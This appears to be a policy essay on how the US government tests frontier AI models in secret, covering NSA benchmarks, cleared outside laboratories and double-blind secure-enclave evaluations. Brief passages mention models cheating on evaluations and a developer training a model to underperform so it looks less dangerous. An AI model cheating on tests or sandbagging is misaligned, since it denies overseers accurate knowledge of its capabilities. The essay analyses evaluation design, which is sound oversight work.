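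The White House has approved a secret request for $9 billion in emergency funding for classified data centres, according to The Next Web, which credits the New York Times. The shortage of these centres also led the White House chief of staff to let the NSA keep using an Anthropic model, although the Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a threat to its supply chain. The approval does not mean that the new computers are working yet, and the money would serve agencies that want to use AI as well as test it.

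The Congressional Research Service points out that the executive order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have to develop the benchmark. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. That claim seems too strong, given CAISI's 40 evaluations, but the NSA has far more people who know how to break into computers.

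### The case for secrecy

Secrecy keeps the test questions out of training data. This matters more for hacking than for many other subjects, because a realistic hacking test may need a whole simulated network with a chain of hidden weaknesses, and experts would have to build another one if the details leaked.

The tests may also contain information that would help an attacker. A good hacking test could include a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet or copy the layout of a real military network. Even the threshold could help a foreign government by showing which abilities worry the United States and perhaps which attacks it thinks it can already stop.

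Companies also have secrets to keep from competitors, such as what an unreleased model can do, when it will come out and which customers will get it first. Some developers would probably leave a voluntary testing program if the government published these details. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

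The encryption discoveries show how a confidential channel can help. According to VandeHei, the companies and the government had discussed the problem privately since the summer. The NSA then issued a public warning and specific guidance, and a few days later OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. If the companies had published their methods in the summer, attackers would have had them before anyone had guidance on how to respond. But the discoveries seem to have come from the companies' own research, so the case supports reporting dangerous findings privately more than it supports keeping the government's rules secret.

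### The case against secrecy

Outsiders often find mistakes in tests. Geomys, for example, reported NIST's faulty ML-DSA test cases because it could see them. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark could go unnoticed for years. The NSA's skilled staff can check one another's work, but they share training and assumptions and may not want to tell their director that a past decision was wrong.

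Under the order, the NSA helps to develop the benchmark, sets the threshold and, most likely, applies it. NIST also combines several roles in its small programme for security software, but it publishes its rules, and private laboratories do the testing. The NSA breaks into foreign computers and uses AI models itself, so it benefits from seeing powerful models early. It could class a model as covered to get access to it, or delay a model that might help the public repair flaws the agency is exploiting. There is no public evidence that it has done either, but nobody outside the government can check.

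Secrecy can also hide favouritism. A bank that becomes a trusted partner can start using a new model before its rivals, and a developer whose review goes quickly can release first. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and that the public shouldn't trust it blindly. Protect Democracy supports rigorous testing, but its lead lawyer told Marcus that testing in secret invites corruption and avoidable mistakes.

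The government could answer many of these objections without revealing any test questions. NIST's genomics test and China's question banks already combine public rules with hidden or changing questions. The United States could publish how a developer applies, how long each step takes, how to challenge a decision, and how many models it has tested and classed as covered.

The companies that take part have already seen the framework, so hiding it doesn't stop them from exploiting its weaknesses. Secrecy mainly keeps the rules from smaller developers, the public and foreign governments. Keeping them from foreign governments is justified only if the seven pages contain something sensitive, such as the threshold. Even then, officials could black that out and release the rest.

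Checking the benchmark itself is harder because a reviewer has to see the questions. Someone with a clearance who doesn't work for the NSA could do it, and some proposals would bring in outside assessors for this.

### What outsiders can tell about the tests

Public evidence shows that the government tests AI models, but not how accurate the tests are. CAISI's 40 evaluations show only how much testing it has done. Even if an independent reviewer checked all 40 and found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 7 per cent.

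Rejected models wouldn't prove much either. If VandeHei is right, the tests have real consequences, but a badly designed test would also reject some models. To judge the tests, an outsider would need to know why the government rejected those models and whether it had cleared others that were just as dangerous.

A benchmark with fewer tasks is also more likely to misclassify a model near the threshold. Suppose a model is covered if it completes at least half of the tasks, and one model has a 47 per cent chance of completing each task. It has about a 31 per cent chance of being wrongly classed as covered on a test of 100 tasks, but only about a 3 per cent chance on a test of 1,000. Outsiders don't know how many tasks the real benchmark has, so they can't tell how much a decision near the threshold depends on luck. They also can't tell whether the testers check for cheating by models, which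 Britain's AI Security Institute found in all five of the leading models it examined.

The threshold will need regular changes as models improve. If it stays where it was in the summer of 2026, every new leading model may soon be covered, and the label will no longer distinguish the unusually dangerous ones. If the NSA raises it, models that would once have had a 30-day review may go without one. The order tells the agencies to "maintain" the benchmark, so they can update it, but the public may never learn of the changes.

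The most useful check would be to compare the government's decisions with what happens after release. If criminals often used models that the NSA had judged not to be covered, the threshold would probably be too high. If trusted partners found and repaired many serious flaws during their early access, that would be evidence that the delay was worthwhile. Outsiders can't make either comparison now, because the government doesn't publish its decisions and the framework has no standard for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. A similar rule in the United States would at least let a cleared reviewer check whether the benchmark had identified the models that caused serious incidents.

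## Could outside laboratories carry out classified AI tests?

Outside laboratories could probably carry out classified AI tests, because private companies already test other equipment against secret requirements. With AI, the developer also has a secret, the model's weights, which it won't give to an organization that might leak them. The government won't show the developer its test items, so the laboratory has to bring the weights and the test items together. Either both sides trust the laboratory with their secrets, or they use technology that hides each side's secret from the other.

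Models whose weights anyone can download are easier to test, because the government can run them on its own computers. The White House told developers in August 2026 that it was leaving these models out of the secret testing programme, as Bennet (2026) reported in *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access*.

### Laboratories that test for leaking signals

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and an eavesdropper with a good antenna can sometimes use them to work out what is on a screen. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and for the measures against it. The government classifies the emission limits in its test standard, so a laboratory needs access to classified information to do the full test.

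The NSA lets private companies do this work and keeps a list of commercial laboratories that government departments, their contractors and eligible manufacturers can use. The NSA says a listed laboratory must meet requirements for its technical methods, security, personnel, equipment and operations. NVLAP examines methods, staff and equipment too, but the NSA must also determine whether the laboratory can protect the secret requirements.

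DTB's *TEMPEST Services* shows some of what this requires. DTB, one of the certified companies, employs its own certified TEMPEST specialists and keeps a test facility separate from its main one. It has worked on more than 100 TEMPEST programmes, for equipment including computers and encrypted radios.

The NSA also certifies products. It says a manufacturer must show that its product meets the standard and that its factory has the controls to ensure later units do too. These controls make sense because a different cable or a badly fitted cover could let signals out.

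TEMPEST testing solves about half of the AI problem, because it gives a laboratory a way to work with secret requirements. It doesn't solve the problem of protecting a model's weights. In TEMPEST testing, the manufacturer lends the laboratory a machine and would lose only that one computer if somebody stole it. Somebody who copied a model's weights would have the whole product, and the developer might never find out.

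### Commercial products in classified systems

The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme also protects classified data without giving product laboratories any secrets. It lets agencies build secure systems from layers of ordinary commercial products. The NSA says its policy is to consider this option first.

A second encryption product on the same connection can still protect the data if the first has a flaw, but it may add no protection if both use the same faulty software library.

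The process has three main steps:

1. A Common Criteria laboratory evaluates the product against a public protection profile.
2. The vendor signs an agreement with the NSA, which may add further requirements. The NSA then puts the product on its components list.
3. An agency combines listed products according to a design that the NSA has published. It can hire a "trusted integrator", a company that meets NSA criteria, to do this.

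NSA says the programme initially aimed to get systems into use in "months, not years". Changes to a system can still cause delay. NSA's *Trusted Integrator List* warns that modifying a component may invalidate its certification, and the programme office wants a statement from NIAP that the change does no harm.

| | TEMPEST testing | Layered commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements the laboratory uses | Classified limits | Public protection profiles |
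| Clearances | Staff who work with the limits need them | Product testers don't need them |
| Facilities | A test site that meets NSA security rules | An ordinary accredited laboratory |
| Oversight | The NSA certifies the laboratory and the product | NIAP reviews the evaluation, and the NSA controls the list and the designs |

An AI programme could copy the layered approach by giving outside laboratories the tests that can be public, such as those for reliability and resistance to known attacks, and keeping a shorter classified test inside the government. Laboratories could then start work without clearances. But under the executive order, a model's hacking ability determines whether it needs special handling, and the government wants to keep that part of the testing secret, so the NSA would still have to do most of its present work.

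### Nuclear tests with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, has tested a commercial AI model using knowledge that it could not share with the developer. It began assessing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Anthropic describes how the two organizations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones:

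1. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment.
2. They wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to see.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate test prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

The NNSA therefore kept its most sensitive knowledge to itself, and Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations. The classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly. It detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms.

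These figures imply that most of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier missed 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts, and those misses made up 3.8 per cent of the whole test, so the harmful share was

3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73 per cent

Anthropic used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If there were 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a 45 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in 80. In real use, nearly all conversations are harmless. If 1 nuclear conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the classifier flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about ten false alarms for each harmful conversation.

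Anthropic found that once the classifier was running, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program had to review several flagged conversations together to identify them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was on. This was a small but useful test because the red-teamers hadn't written their prompts with the classifier in mind.

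The results are about the filter, not about how much Claude knew about building a nuclear weapon, which the NNSA examined in its secret tests. The more important lesson for an outside laboratory is that an agency can sometimes turn classified knowledge into something less sensitive that still works. This is probably easier with a list of warning signs than with a hacking test, where the secret may be the exact flaw the model has to find.

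The Energy Department's national laboratories helped build the classifier, and ten of them joined the TRAINS Taskforce when it started in 2024. The taskforce advises on CAISI's evaluations. Universities and companies run nearly all of these laboratories under contract, as FFRDCs. So some organizations outside the civil service already help the government test AI in secret.

### FFRDCs as assessors

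In October 2026, a policy memo by Mingyan Liu proposed giving federally funded research and development centres a formal role in the NSA's testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names four candidates: a MITRE centre for national security engineering, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The four already do cybersecurity work for the agencies that run the programme.

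Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that an outside assessor could catch mistakes the agency would miss. It might also persuade more developers to take part, since they currently can't tell whether the NSA treats every company alike. Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and limits on outside work stop them from depending on AI companies for money.

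The full text, which also appears in Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, describes how the scheme would work:

1. The agencies write the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns the test to an FFRDC.
3. The developer gives the FFRDC access to the model, and the FFRDC tests it on isolated computers and keeps complete logs.
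4. The FFRDC reports whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined".
5. The director of the NSA makes the final decision.

The "undetermined" option would be valuable for a model close to the threshold, where luck can decide the result of a short test.

Liu estimates that the scheme would cost $30 million to $75 million in its first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. With 15 to 30 evaluations in the first year, each would cost $1 million to $5 million. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1 per cent of the 6,053 that Congress currently allows for defence FFRDCs. Liu calls the staffing figures very general and hypothetical, because the public can't see how the Defense Department divides those staff-years.

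The plan allows 20 to 30 staff-years for the evaluations themselves, or about one per evaluation. Finishing one staff-year of work in 30 days takes about 12 people, so the team could handle about two models at a time. CAISI has agreements with five developers. If each released a model every two months, there would be 30 a year, the top of Liu's range. If three models arrived in the same week, one would be delayed.

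Liu also admits that coordination between agencies would probably take extra time. The memo calls this manageable because the contracts and buildings already exist, but it doesn't estimate the delay. A delay of a few days would be significant in a 30-day review, though not in a yearly audit.

### How independent is an FFRDC?

FFRDCs are much more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would assign the tests and pay for them. FFRDCs must also disclose their activities fully to their sponsors. A centre that often contradicted the NSA might reasonably worry about losing future work.

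The Federation of American Scientists memo concedes that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still be better than an agency checking its own work. This seems right for mistakes in running the test. A separate team might notice a broken tool or a bad prompt, and a later reviewer could examine its logs.

An FFRDC would help less with a badly chosen benchmark or threshold, because the agencies would still write both. The director could also reject the FFRDC's findings without the public knowing. A rule could require the director to explain any rejection in writing, with copies to the congressional intelligence committees. That would make an inconvenient report harder to ignore and still keep the test secret.

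Liu considers CAISI a poor alternative because it has a small budget and isn't a national security agency. But CAISI already tests unreleased models, and its agreements allow classified testing. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called CAISI the "right institutional home" in government for advancing evaluation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The group's members may prefer a body whose dealings with companies are voluntary. Still, CAISI's experience is a good reason to involve it even if FFRDCs do the classified work.

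### Running the test without sharing the secrets

Whoever does the testing, the model has to process the test items on some computer. The choice of computer determines who can see the model and who can see the items.

The easiest way to run the tests is on the developer's cloud. The model's weights stay where they are, but the developer's computers have to process the test items. A promise not to keep records helps with ordinary private tests, but classified tests also require the government to have approved that part of the cloud and cleared the people who run it.

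With a government enclave (a closed network under government control), the developer bears the risk instead. The developer delivers an encrypted copy of the weights, and cleared staff load it onto the network, run the test and delete the copy. The developer can't see the test items, but it has to trust those staff not to copy the weights or use the model for something else. An FFRDC or a cleared company could also run such a network. The government's shortage of advanced chips limits how many models it can test this way.

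Secure hardware could hide both secrets. Some processors can create a "secure enclave", a protected area in which a program's memory stays encrypted, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software inside, which lets outsiders check what is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organizations can use one:

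1. One side rents the hardware. It can turn the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side checks the signed fingerprint against the software it expects.
3. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test so that they can write code that works with the real ones.
4. Each side uploads its secret material, then reviews and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

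The code may also contain secrets, so each side can black out parts of its own code. The software guarantees that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening an internet connection.

### What the trials have shown

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this purpose, ran a small trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI institute in 2024. They tested GPT-2, an old public model, using five rows of a public biology dataset. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the exercise took 28 minutes, of which only 71 seconds were spent moving the files and running the test. The participants spent nearly all the rest preparing and approving the work, and they were already on a call together. That stage could take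 weeks between organizations with separate lawyers and security offices.

A later trial, in 2026, used real confidential material. Google DeepMind supplied its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, and two evaluators, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the non-profit AVERI, supplied unreleased prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) suggested that the method would be especially important for cybersecurity tests and government evaluators.

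The trial was an advance, but it fell short of what a classified test would need. Google's model relied on private code that would have taken too long to rewrite, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything that ran alongside its prompts. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit, but an intelligence agency might not.

The evaluators also had to trust the company they were hiding their prompts from. In theory, a secure enclave is safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break into it. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the report on the software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators had to trust Google more because it signed and verified the report. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would protect the evaluators better.

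Size is another limit, because the trial used only one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 such chips. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the timing of those exchanges could reveal something about the model. A hacking test would also need its whole simulated network inside the protected area.

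Mathematics can replace some of the trust in hardware. In secure multi-party computation, each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking parts and gives them to different computers. Suppose the secrets are 7, split into 3 and 4, and 5, split into 9 and −4. One computer gets 3 and 9, and the other gets 4 and −4. Each computer adds its own numbers, and they combine the results, 12 and 0, to find the total, 12, although neither had the 7 or the 5. Multiplication is harder because the computers have to exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for each word. For large models, secure multi-party computation is still far slower than a secure enclave, which slows the computing by less than 5 per cent.

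CAISI is studying methods of this kind. In March 2026, it signed a research agreement with OpenMined that covers evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026), so CAISI may not be able to use the results in a classified test for some time.

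| Where the test runs | Who can see the items | Who can see the weights | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cloud | Tester and developer | Developer | Tester, and the developer if it keeps records |
| Government enclave | Tester | Developer, and perhaps the staff who run the network | Tester, who decides what to tell the developer |
| Secure hardware | Tester | Developer | Whoever both sides choose |
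| Secure multi-party computation | Tester | Developer | Whoever both sides choose |

The last two rows assume that the technology works as intended, but even then the results can reveal secrets. A developer that learned which of 200 tasks its model had failed could guess some of their contents, whereas a simple "covered" or "not covered" would reveal very little. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, a 2025 paper, accordingly lists output privacy separately from input privacy.

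Another reason to hide the test items is that a developer who knew them could train its model to do badly on those tasks so that it appears less dangerous, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out.

### Four possible testers

The government could do the tests itself, assign them to an FFRDC, hire a cleared private laboratory, or let the developer run them while officials watch.

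| Tester | Speed | Secrecy | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Quick if it has enough staff and chips | Few people see the items, but the developer may have to hand over its weights | Independent of the developer, but checks its own work | Knows real attacks well, but struggles to match industry pay |
| FFRDC | Slower, because another organization has to coordinate | Already has cleared staff and secure buildings | Independent of the developer, but not of its sponsor | Strong in cybersecurity, and freer to recruit than an agency |
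| Cleared private laboratory | Slow to set up, though several could share the work later | More organizations hold the secrets | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Varies, and few AI specialists have clearances |
| Developer under supervision | Probably the quickest, since the model is already running | The weights stay put, but the developer's cleared staff may see the items | Weakest | Knows the model best |

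Supervised testing by the developer is more useful than its low independence suggests, because the developer's engineers know which prompts and tools bring out the model's abilities. An outside team could spend much of a 30-day review finding out. But a low score would spare the developer the review, so the engineers have a reason not to try very hard. Supervisors would have to confirm that the right model was being tested, choose the test items themselves and make some of their own attempts to bring out the model's abilities.

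Developers already decide how to use outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents leading AI companies, says its members engage these assessors at the times and depths most likely to give useful results. That may be efficient, but a government that needs an independent answer can't leave the timing and depth to the company.

Private laboratories could add the most capacity in the long run. At present, outside AI evaluators often have few resources and see little of how developers build their models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. The government would have to pay for secure facilities and wait for staff to get clearances. Each new laboratory also adds a place where the test could leak. If each had a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, five laboratories would have about a 5 per cent chance between them.

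FFRDCs could be available sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that FFRDCs can compete with industry for staff in a way that ordinary government offices can't. That advantage is limited because AI companies can pay far more than most non-profit laboratories.

An FFRDC could provide a useful check on the NSA by repeating only a random sample of the agency's tests. It could do this after the decisions, so the 30-day review would take no longer. Suppose the NSA tested 30 models in a year and misjudged three. If the FFRDC repeated five of the tests and made no mistakes itself, it would have about a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors. If it repeated ten, the chance would be about 72 per cent.
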